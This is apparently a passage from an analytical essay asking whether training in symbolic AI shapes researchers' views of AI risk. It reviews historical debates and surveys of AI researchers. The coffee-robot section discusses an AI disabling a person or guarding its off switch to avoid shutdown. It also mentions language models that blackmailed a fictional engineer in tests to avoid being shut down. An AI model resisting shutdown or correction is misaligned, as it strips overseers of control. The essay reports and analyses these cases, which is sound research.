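Debates have an advantage over separate essays as evidence for the carry-over claim, because the participants face the same question at the same time, so progress in AI between statements can't explain their disagreement. But only a debate about risk tests the claim, since researchers who disagree about what neural networks can do may agree about how dangerous they are. The two sides must also differ in their training, not just in the research they currently favour.

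### The perceptron controversy

The first big public dispute began in July 1958, when the US Office of Naval Research presented Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron to the press. Rosenblatt simulated the machine on an IBM computer and showed it squares placed on the left or right of a field. In 100 trials, it identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, reproduce and be conscious. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) used interviews and published papers to reconstruct what followed.

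Marvin Minsky of MIT argued with Rosenblatt at conferences for several years. In about 1963 Minsky and Seymour Papert began a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do, which became their 1969 book. The best-known example needs only two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. A perceptron with one layer of weights answers "yes" if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than a threshold t. To say "yes" only when the inputs differ, it has to meet four conditions:

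| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | Yes | w1 > t |
| 0, 1 | Yes | w2 > t |
| 1, 1 | No | w1 + w2 ≤ t |

The two middle conditions make w1 + w2 greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights will work. A network with a second layer of weights can do the task, and one learned it in the 1980s after 2,232 training cycles. Papert (1988) remarked in *One AI or Many?* that an observer could be impressed either that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly.

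Minsky and Papert's proofs applied to machines with one layer. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the machines to more layers would be sterile. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken a provisional step for the finished design. Rosenblatt himself had published a list of fifteen unsolved problems in 1962, including how to train several layers. The two sides largely agreed about the abilities of existing perceptrons but disagreed about what later ones might do.

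The controversy was about capability. In Olazaran's account, danger comes up mainly in newspaper coverage. An Oklahoma paper called the perceptron a "Frankenstein monster", and Rosenblatt complained that such headlines hardly inspired scientific confidence. Symbolic AI got similar coverage in 1970, when *Life* magazine wrote about Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic programs. The article attributed to Minsky a prediction, which he denied making, that a machine of average human intelligence would exist within three to eight years and would then educate itself until its powers were "incalculable".

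The researchers did raise opacity, but as a complaint about bad science. Minsky and Papert wrote of a "mystique" around machines that store information throughout the network rather than in any one place. They feared that this idea would mislead engineers, as it had earlier misled biologists and psychologists, but they did not suggest that such a machine might hurt someone.

The controversy was mostly between people who had given up on neural networks and people who had not, rather than between people with different training. Minsky and Papert had both worked on neural networks before they criticized them, and they first met at a conference where they presented overlapping papers on perceptron-like machines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute built neural networks until its funding ran out in 1966, then switched to symbolic robotics and built the robot Shakey.

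Working on perceptrons taught Papert, one of the most famous critics of neural networks, to distrust confident intuitions about them, which goes against the carry-over claim. He and Minsky had years of experience with perceptrons, but they sometimes needed years more to prove an intuition or find that it was seriously flawed. This left him with "a deep respect for the extraordinary difficulty of being sure" what a computational system can do.

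### Fodor and Pylyshyn against Smolensky

When interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s, the argument moved from machines to the human mind. The most influential attack was *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. The paper starts from the observation that mental abilities come in related groups. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. This is what one would expect if people build thoughts from parts, as they build sentences, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them.

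In a neural network, by contrast, units affect each other only through weights, and someone could choose weights that allow the first thought but not the second. Neural networks therefore fail to explain why human minds are so orderly. A network built to store and combine symbols would have the right abilities, but the symbols would explain those abilities, and the network would only be the hardware.

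Their main opponent was Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he proposed a level of description between symbols and neurons, whose variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. His answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, as Olazaran summarizes it, used the example of a cup with coffee. The pattern of activity for this idea has one part for the cup and one for the coffee, but the second part represents coffee as it appears in a cup. The pattern for coffee in a tin would be different. On this view, a thought has parts that change with context, whereas a symbol stays the same wherever it occurs.

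If Smolensky is right, rules describe a network only approximately. He and three colleagues, including Hinton, had written in 1986 that such approximations would often be useful but sometimes wrong, in which case researchers would have to study the individual units.

Nobody in this dispute argued about danger, though some remarks now sound like warnings about emergent behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained in a footnote that researchers had not used mathematics to find the limits of neural networks and so had little idea what the networks were good for in general. Danny Hillis, who designed a parallel computer called the Connection Machine, wrote in 1989 that the idea of intelligence emerging from a large network was seductive because it let builders skip the work of understanding intelligence. He considered this impractical rather than dangerous. Hillis was right that builders lacked this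 understanding, but he overestimated how much that would hold them back, since developers have made a lot of progress by training larger networks without it.

Training in symbolic AI did not determine a researcher's view in these debates. John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, had spent decades trying to express common sense in logic. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, his comment on Smolensky's paper, McCarthy (1987) found the intermediate level plausible enough to be worth exploring. He was even more interested in Smolensky's conjecture that symbols are not enough by themselves, especially where intuition matters.

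### Marcus against Bengio and Lange

Gary Marcus, the best-known critic of neural networks in recent public debates, trained in cognitive science and is not a veteran of symbolic AI. He concluded from experiments with seven-month-old infants that babies can generalize symbolic knowledge. In December 2019 he debated Yoshua Bengio in Montreal about the best way forward for AI. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic programs. Bengio agreed that AI needed deliberate reasoning but wanted neural networks to learn it.

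Three months later Marcus debated Danny Lange, head of AI at Unity, which makes software for games and simulations. MIT Technology Review published an edited version as *A debate between AI experts shows a battle over the technology's future* (2020). Lange compared imitating the human brain to building a mechanical horse when people want faster transport. Marcus found this ironic, because he remembered Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be based on neurology.

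Lange accepted opacity more openly than anyone else in these debates. He said that a neural network with enough data and the right structure learns abstractions that "we as humans cannot interpret", and that these make it very efficient at many tasks. In the printed version, Marcus did not object to this, but he complained that the abstractions were too shallow. One network had learned to play the video game Breakout better than any person, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle a few pixels. Another labeled a baseball covered in foam as an espresso.

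Marcus accepted that more data might prevent some mistakes like the espresso one, but said there would always be cases nobody had thought of. Lange answered that such mistakes came from training on too few images. Developers could also use simulated data to correct an unbalanced sample. If 90% of the people in street recordings are adults, a self-driving car should still practise on equal numbers of adults and children.

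The debate was about risk, since an unreliable car can kill someone, but neither man discussed systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. The CoinRun agent did this when it skillfully ran past the coin. Its failure may be harder to notice than that of the Breakout player, which lost its skill when the game changed. Neither man had a background in expert systems, so the debate can't show whether such a background leads researchers to overlook this kind of failure.

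### Would a coffee robot resist shutdown?

The debate most directly about loss of control took place in 2019, in the comments on a Facebook post by Yann LeCun. He had posted an essay, written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

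Stuart Russell replied with a deliberately simple case. A robot's only reward is for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is p, the robot can expect the following:

value of leaving the button alone = 1 − p

value of pressing the button = 1

However small p is, pressing the button is better, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct or a desire for power. Staying switched on and gaining power help with almost any final goal, an idea researchers call "instrumental convergence".

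LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to leave out the safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. Adding a safeguard works in Russell's example. If the designers subtract a penalty c for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − c, and the robot does not press it whenever c is larger than p, the chance of being switched off. If that chance is 1%, a penalty of 0.02 is enough.

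Zador doubted that attacking people would be a robot's best strategy, because they might retaliate. That risk would deter the robot without anyone having to program a penalty. If the robot were too powerful for retaliation to threaten it, he argued, it could protect itself just as well by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that people should also avoid building a robot that nobody can switch off.

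The force field also exposes a weakness in LeCun's remedy. A penalty for disabling people does not apply to a robot that only guards its switch, so its expected value is still the full 1. The designers would need a second penalty, and then more for any other methods the robot found. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such conditions to write down, and that companies have strong incentives to profit from AI before it is safe enough.

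LeCun also argued that designers could add terms to the objective when problems appeared, that people could physically attack the machine, and that a second AI built only to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power. He gave Facebook as an example of correction, since it had stopped maximizing clicks and later stopped using time spent in its app as a criterion. Russell thought this proved his own point, because designers had given a system connected to billions of people the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since it shows that designers make such errors and can sometimes correct them.

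By the end of the debate, LeCun suggested that both sides accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. They differed over the risk of accidentally building a system that had a bad objective nobody could change and was powerful enough to threaten humanity. Bengio suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not. He also pointed out that as systems become more powerful, mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

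In a later review, Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, criticized both sides for not discussing how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a trained system would learn to seek it. Russell's calculation proves only that seeking power is best in the case he described. Zador guessed, without calculating it, that killing everyone would almost never be the best strategy. Language models have since blackmailed a fictional engineer in some tests to avoid being shut down, so self-preserving behaviour can appear without anyone programming it. This doesn't confirm Russell's explanation, because a model trained on human writing may be imitating how people behave under threat.

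The participants' views on risk did not follow their training. LeCun and Bengio are both pioneers of neural networks, but Bengio took the danger more seriously and liked Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about their objectives. Russell began his career in logic, and Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher, began hers in logic programming and constraint-based reasoning. But Rossi was more optimistic than Russell and asked why anyone would build a coffee robot without teaching it human priorities.

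LeCun, who has no background in expert systems, came closest to the habit of assuming that a system's goal is the one its designers wrote down. He expected AI to be much easier to control than people because engineers can directly modify its objective function. They can, but the function only scores the model during training. LeCun noted that the AI systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then did their tasks without using the objective, and he concluded that they could not spontaneously deviate from their original behaviour. But the CoinRun agent also acted without using its objective, so nothing corrected it when it ran past the coin.

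Russell's argument was also about objectives that designers specify. Nobody in the exchange mentioned that a network trained on a correct objective could learn a different one, although Bengio warned that learned measures of good behaviour tend to be biased. The first experiments on this problem, called goal misgeneralization, came out two years later, so the date of the exchange may explain the omission better than the participants' professional backgrounds do.

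### The safety case for neurosymbolic AI

Rossi hoped that combining symbolic reasoning with machine learning would help align AI with human values. Many advocates of this combination, called neurosymbolic AI, now make safety one of their main arguments. In *AI beyond ChatGPT*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) objects that developers of language models use human feedback to correct faults one at a time, which he considers too costly and unable to solve the underlying problem. He proposes a cycle in which engineers extract rules from a partly trained network, reason formally about what it has learned, and build the resulting knowledge back into the network before training it further. The cycle is meant to produce, among other things, descriptions of the network's modules that engineers can verify, and fairness requirements written in logic. In one case he describes, researchers extracted rules from a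 network that predicted problem gambling and tested it for indirect gender bias.

Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told *Nature* that the approach might suit military and medical decisions because people can understand the symbolic part. Rodney Brooks's 2026 proposal to keep language models "boxed in" is a looser version of the same idea.

Rules can provide guarantees if they control what a network can do. If the waterworks' program cannot start a pump until a rule has confirmed that the pressure gauge reads below a limit, no network output can start the pump while the gauge reads above that limit. This guarantee depends on the gauge, and in many neurosymbolic systems a neural network takes the gauge's place.

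The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao built a system in which a neural network recognizes the objects in a scene and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a purely neural system would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. The combined system needed a tenth as many, and reached 92% with a hundredth as many. But the symbolic program can't detect when the network has mistaken metal for rubber, so its answer can be wrong even if every step of its reasoning is valid. MYCIN had less of this problem because a doctor supplied the observations.

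Extracted rules may also misdescribe the network. Researchers call how closely the rules match the network "fidelity", and d'Avila Garcez recommends it as one of the measures for managing risk. If fidelity means the share of cases in which the rules and the network agree, rules with 99% fidelity misdescribe the network in 100 of every 10,000 cases, and fidelity does not measure how serious those errors are. Even perfect fidelity can mislead. The rule "run to the coin" would have matched the CoinRun agent's behaviour on every training level, so an engineer who extracted it would have approved a goal the agent did not have.

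A readable logical formula can also fail to match what a person meant. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described asking GPT-3 to translate into Cyc's logical language a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked right at first, but it represented the date as touching the object. Current models make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to check that the formula matches the meaning of the sentence. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling adds that common-sense rules have many exceptions, and considers Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

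Other critics doubt that these combinations will work well enough to be worth building. In the *Nature* article that *Scientific American* reprinted, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that adding hand-crafted symbolic parts is probably a mistake. LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. These objections concern capability, but they also affect safety, since companies are unlikely to adopt a safer design that performs much worse.

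A researcher can want readable systems without fearing a takeover. D'Avila Garcez calls frontier AI high-risk because nobody is accountable for the misinformation it spreads, not because it may take over humanity. The misplacement version of the carry-over claim predicts roughly this combination of strong concern about opacity and little concern about loss of control, but he could have reached his position by judging the evidence rather than through habit.

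### Rivalry for money and prestige

Each side had practical reasons to criticize the other. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural-network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines but did not seem to be getting anywhere. Papert admitted some hostility behind the 1969 book and said that he and Minsky had been partly driven by seeing funds wasted on neural networks. He retold the story as a fairy tale in which symbolic AI wants the riches of "Lord DARPA", the Pentagon's research agency, and sends the two of them to kill Snow White.

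Some of the bitterness came from unequal funding. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when the Pentagon agency then called ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA chose to fund symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt never got the money he wanted for a large machine. Olazaran (1996) argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that the usual story, in which Minsky and Papert's proofs showed neural networks to be a dead end, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and helped justify it.

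Olazaran's method favours this conclusion. His school of sociology treats technical superiority as the outcome of a controversy, never as its cause, so he was unlikely to decide that Rosenblatt lost because his machines did not work. Yet his evidence shows that the technical problems were serious. Several groups were struggling to train networks with more than one layer, and two of the three main groups had given up before the 1969 book appeared.

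Goel describes how the rivalry affects what each camp sees. Neural-network researchers may say that an image-recognition network started with no prior knowledge, while symbolic researchers find knowledge in its structure and in the features its designers chose as inputs. Both camps could claim credit for AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a symbolic tree search. In 1988 Goel and two colleagues argued that the hard work was finding out how knowledge divides a complex task into simpler ones, and that this mattered more than whether symbols or networks carried out the steps.

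Goel's doubt about why symbolic researchers complain of opacity can also be applied to the neural-network side, where commercial interests are involved. Lange recommended simulated data as a remedy for bias while working for a company that helps AI laboratories build simulated training environments. LeCun worked for Facebook when he cited its change of objective as evidence that companies correct their mistakes.

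Statements that go against the speaker's interests are better evidence of what the speaker believes. McCarthy did not help the case for logic by taking Smolensky's proposal seriously, and Papert weakened his own authority by admitting that his intuitions about perceptrons had often taken years of work to confirm or reject. Both men judged neural networks more cautiously than the carry-over claim would suggest, but they were writing about what networks could do, and none of the symbolic researchers in these debates made a comparable admission about danger.

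## What surveys of AI researchers can show

Surveys reach thousands of researchers who have never argued about AI risk in public, so they could test the carry-over claim far better than the opinions of a few famous people. That would require asking whether respondents learned the field by working on rule-based systems. None of the surveys described here does so, though they ask about details such as employer, country and seniority. The closest question comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed the field four times since 2016. Its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, asked which area of AI people had worked in longest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports the results, doesn't compare views on risk between areas.

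Surveys therefore provide indirect evidence. They can show whether people who never wrote rules for expert systems hold the opinions that are supposed to come from writing them. They can also show whether long careers, ties to certain conferences or a belief in symbolic methods are correlated with particular views on risk.

### AI as a controllable tool

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements. The same people tended to agree with three of them: that future AIs will be tools without their own goals (37% agreed), that catastrophic risks are generally overstated (43%) and that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly (35%). They also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI)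 sooner and to know less about safety research. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool" and contrasts it with "AI as uncontrollable agent", whose holders expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

The tool outlook closely resembles the understatement version of the carry-over claim. Field describes people with this outlook as seeing AI as comparable to other software, but this is an interpretation, since none of the nine statements mentions software.

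Academics made up two-thirds of the sample, and they had a median of about five years' experience in machine-learning jobs. Most of them therefore entered the field decades after the expert-systems boom. The question counted only machine-learning experience, so a few may have built expert systems in an earlier career, but there can't be many. People can evidently come to see AI as a controllable tool without having built an expert system. Veterans of expert systems might still hold this view more often than others, but Field's data can't show whether they do. A veteran who says "just turn it off" may have got the idea from the same sources as younger colleagues.

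Field suspects that the tool outlook comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The relationship is weaker for other pairs of answers. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, which the coffee-robot example illustrated, correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, since people who think the risks are overstated have little reason to read about them. Field had respondents read one of four short texts, including an argument by Stuart Russell, and their opinions hardly changed.

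In this survey's results, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had only heard of it or had never heard of it. The abstract misstates this by saying that only 21% had heard of it. The comparisons between professions are also unreliable, because there seem to have been only seven safety researchers. Every average score for that group is a whole number of sevenths.

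### How opacity ranks among researchers' worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, sometimes placing an answer in more than one.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
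| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Black boxes | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

About 140 people gave answers in the black-box category, which includes worries about explanation, interpretability and transparency. Far more worried about what users might do with AI. Some respondents (1.4%) said that nothing worried them, including one who wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software."

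O'Donovan and colleagues treat the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it gets in public debate. But a question about someone's main worry measures their priorities, not what they expect to happen. A researcher who gives human extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation because it is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the median respondent gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance.

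Researchers also expect opacity and surprising behaviour far more often than they name either as their main worry. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20% of respondents gave better than even odds that users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. For 2043, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% thought the same of some systems frequently surprising people. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits for which the median answer was below an even chance that any leading system would have it.

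These answers provide little evidence about the misplacement version of the carry-over claim, because no survey asked about goal misgeneralization, the failure that people trained on rules seem most likely to miss. The closest question summarized Russell's argument that an advanced AI would pursue the objective its designers wrote down, even if they had meant something else. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But a researcher could accept the argument and still assume that a correct objective would give the system the right goal.

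More recent work uses broader categories. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, while 21.6% picked dangerous capabilities. Both could involve a model that nobody controls or one that does exactly what a criminal tells it to, so these choices don't show whether an expert expects misgeneralized goals.

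O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers a question from a survey of the British public about how far AI systems should explain their decisions, even if that makes them less accurate. On average, researchers cared less about explanations than the public did. The comparison is rough, because the researchers came from 92 countries, but it is relevant to the overstatement version, which says that years of reading rule traces make people demand explanations. Very few members of the public have ever seen a rule trace, so people commonly want explanations without that experience, and a veteran's wish for them needs no special cause.

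### Certainty at one step removed

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered another account of misplaced confidence in a technology, based on his research into nuclear missile guidance. The people who build a technology know its weaknesses first-hand and are fairly uncertain about it. People one step removed, such as managers who rely on it, see mostly the finished results and are the most certain. People further away, including those who back a rival technology, are highly uncertain. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because the middle group sits in a dip on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues cite this idea as a reason to expect more uncertainty among AI researchers than among people one step removed from the research.

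The two accounts lead to different predictions about two people who wrote expert systems together in 1988, one of whom now trains language models while the other runs a bank's software department and buys them. If early training shapes their judgment, they should make similar mistakes about neural networks. If distance from the technology matters more, the manager should be more certain than the model builder, and about as certain as a younger manager who has never seen a rule base. On this second account, a third colleague who still works on logic would count as a backer of a rival technology and should doubt what neural networks can do. Douglas Lenat, the creator of Cyc, fits this description. So a veteran's present job could produce confidence or distrust that looks like an effect of having worked on expert systems.

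O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their results support the idea that distance makes a technology more enchanting, but their evidence is thin. They mainly compare researchers with the British public, and the public was less enchanted. In a separate British survey, 28% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. The public also doesn't represent MacKenzie's middle group well, because that group is people who depend on a technology professionally. O'Donovan and colleagues did ask how much of each respondent's job involved AI, but three-quarters answered "mostly", leaving few people at the distance where certainty should peak.

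### Belief in symbolic structure and fear of catastrophe

The closest existing test of the carry-over claim is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analysed responses from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. They responded in May and June 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT, so their answers are dated. But unlike later surveys, this one asked the same people about both hand-designed structure and catastrophe.

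In one survey of AI researchers, 51% agreed that expert-designed structure, such as symbolic systems, would be necessary to solve some important real-world problems in NLP, and 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. If sympathy for symbolic methods made people play down the danger, the two answers should have a strong negative correlation, or a strong positive one if it made them exaggerate the danger.

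The actual correlation is weak. Michael and colleagues list the twenty strongest correlations between answers from different parts of the survey, and this pair is not among them. The weakest on the list is 0.28, so the correlation between these two answers is at most that large in either direction. A person's view on expert-designed structure therefore accounts for no more than about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in their view on catastrophe. The two views could still be modestly related, since any correlation above 0.11 would be statistically significant with this many respondents.

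Michael and colleagues also looked for clusters of answers that tend to vary together. The largest, which they call "scaling maximalism", accounts for 11.7% of the variation in the data. It includes the beliefs that language models understand language and that explicit linguistic structure is unnecessary. Another, "concern about fast progress", includes the view that recent work is a step towards AGI. The view that an AI catastrophe is plausible appears among the leading answers of a third cluster, "deep learning pessimism", but not of the other two. This third cluster also includes the beliefs that research on explainable models and on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track.

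That third cluster combines fear of catastrophe with doubts about whether researchers will ever understand their models. On the overstatement version, we would expect this combination in people who miss their rule traces. But belief in linguistic structure is not among the cluster's leading answers, so the worry seems to have other sources. The cluster accounts for only 5.2% of the variation, though, and Michael and colleagues warn against using any of the clusters to reason about individuals.

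A belief in structure is also different from training in it. Some young researchers think that neural networks will need symbolic parts, and some veterans have given up on the idea. The survey has one measure closer to training, the year in which people first published research in NLP. A fifth of the respondents, about 65 people, gave a year before 2009, and the earliest was 1985. If these 65 had the same underlying views as the other 262, chance alone would still produce a gap between the two groups. Its typical size, the standard error, is

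√(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/65 + 1/262)) ≈ 0.067

or about 6.7 percentage points. By the usual standard, a gap has to be nearly twice that, about 13 points, before researchers can rule out chance. The share who find a catastrophe plausible would have to be about 46% among the older group and 33% among the rest, or 26% and 39%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the survey would need one of about 19 points.

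Even that calculation is too generous, because most of the 65 probably did not train on rule-based methods. Statistical methods took over from hand-written grammars during the 1990s, so someone who first published in 2003 most likely learned statistics. Suppose that a quarter of the group had trained on rules and that this training made them 20 percentage points less likely to find catastrophe plausible. The share of the whole group who find it plausible would fall by only 5 points, well within the range of chance. The survey could therefore miss a large effect on people trained on rules, and it can exclude only an effect large enough to show up in a group made up mostly of other people.

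Michael and colleagues found that the ten strongest links between personal characteristics and answers involved gender, country, employer and membership of an under-represented minority, and that none involved seniority. Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents as a whole to find a catastrophe plausible.

### Long careers and different conferences

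The larger AI Impacts survey includes more people with long careers, but it can't separate veterans of symbolic AI from everyone else. Grace and colleagues found that time in the field had no significant effect on when respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task. That forecast concerns capability rather than danger. They published comparisons of answers about danger by employer, region and how much respondents had thought about the subject, but not by length of career. Academics and people in industry both gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so people active before 1995 must have been a small minority.

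The conference where a researcher publishes is another imperfect proxy for their training. AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general and have traditionally published much of the work on logic, planning and knowledge representation, while NeurIPS and ICML specialize in machine learning. The 2022 survey covered only NeurIPS and ICML. A year later, AI Impacts added AAAI, IJCAI and two more machine-learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the results by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that authors from the new and original venues had similar opinions. This is slight evidence against a large difference between the traditions. It would be stronger if the comparison had separated AAAI and IJCAI from the other new venues, and if machine learning did not now make up so much of the programme at both conferences.

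Earlier surveys did find differences between groups, but self-selection explains them more easily than training does. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI already think the subject matters, whatever they studied. In 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned people at ICML, IJCAI and a Prague meeting on human-level AI. Those at the Prague meeting expected AI to be able to take over most human work significantly sooner than the others did. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people who attended conferences on AGI and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. On average, the AGI group gave a 24% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity, while the most-cited authors gave 8%.

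The closest thing to a poll of veteran AI researchers is a one-question survey from 2016. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked the 193 fellows of the AAAI, the main American AI association, when they expected superintelligence, defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The AAAI names fellows for contributions sustained over many years. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded in MIT Technology Review that the experts did not consider superintelligence a threat to humanity.

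Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about the danger of superintelligence from a question about when it would arrive. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen "more than 25 years" and might still have wanted the field to start preparing at once. They also pointed to Müller and Bostrom's poll, in which more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. Dafoe and Russell are right that Etzioni's question was about timing, so his poll doesn't show what the fellows thought of the risk.

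Etzioni didn't separate his results by research tradition either; he published only the totals. The fellows who gave their names included Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of Stanford's early work on expert systems, and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer. Comparing fellows who had worked on expert systems with those who had worked on neural networks would have tested whether that experience affects judgments about risk, with age and seniority roughly equal.

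A newer survey of 475 AAAI members, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, has a related problem. In 2025, 76% of its respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association's symbolic roots may not explain this result, because other samples expressed similar doubts. Only 17% of the language researchers in 2022 thought that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, and 27% of Field's mostly young sample thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI.

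Doubts about capability also affect answers about risk. In O'Donovan and colleagues' data, 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. A veteran of expert systems might be calm because they expect neural networks to stop improving, even if they understand how opaque the networks are. That forecast could be wrong, but the error would be different from assuming that someone can fix a network by finding and deleting a faulty rule. Surveys that collect only a probability of disaster can't separate these two reasons for a low estimate.

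### Who answers and how the question is worded

Thomas Dietterich declined to answer the 2023 AI Impacts survey. He thought many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already expect AI to lead to disaster. He had a point about the wording. In one question, respondents must assume that machines better than people at every task will exist, then assign percentages totaling 100% to five outcomes, including "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

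The survey's own results show how much wording matters. AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to different versions of the question about extinction:

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Human inability to control" advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

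Loss of control is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. The means differed by 3.2 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. Their estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on its form, and were much lower when it included examples of very unlikely events. If veterans and others reacted differently to such cues, their answers to a survey could differ even if they believed the same things.

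Refusals like Dietterich's could also bias the results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from October 2025, Katja Grace reports that a tiny informal poll suggested that around 10% of those who didn't respond might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely. About 18,500 invitations reached a working address and 15% of recipients replied, so 10% of the rest would be nearly 1,600 people. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, and the other nonrespondents would have answered as the respondents did, the share of researchers giving such an outcome at least a 5% chance would fall from 57.8% to about 53%. The median would stay at 5%, which supports Grace's view that such refusals make little difference to the headline figure.

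The same reasoning is less reassuring for veterans, who are a small part of the sample. If a third of the veterans who didn't respond had refused for Dietterich's reasons, the same assumptions would reduce their share to about 41% and their median to below 5%. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents by gender and region, among other things, and found that women and people who had studied in Asia were less likely to reply. It can't make this comparison for people trained on rule-based systems, because it doesn't know who they are.

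Response rates can also mislead because they depend on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people (4.3%) included in the final analysis. By either count, more than 90% of the people invited are missing.

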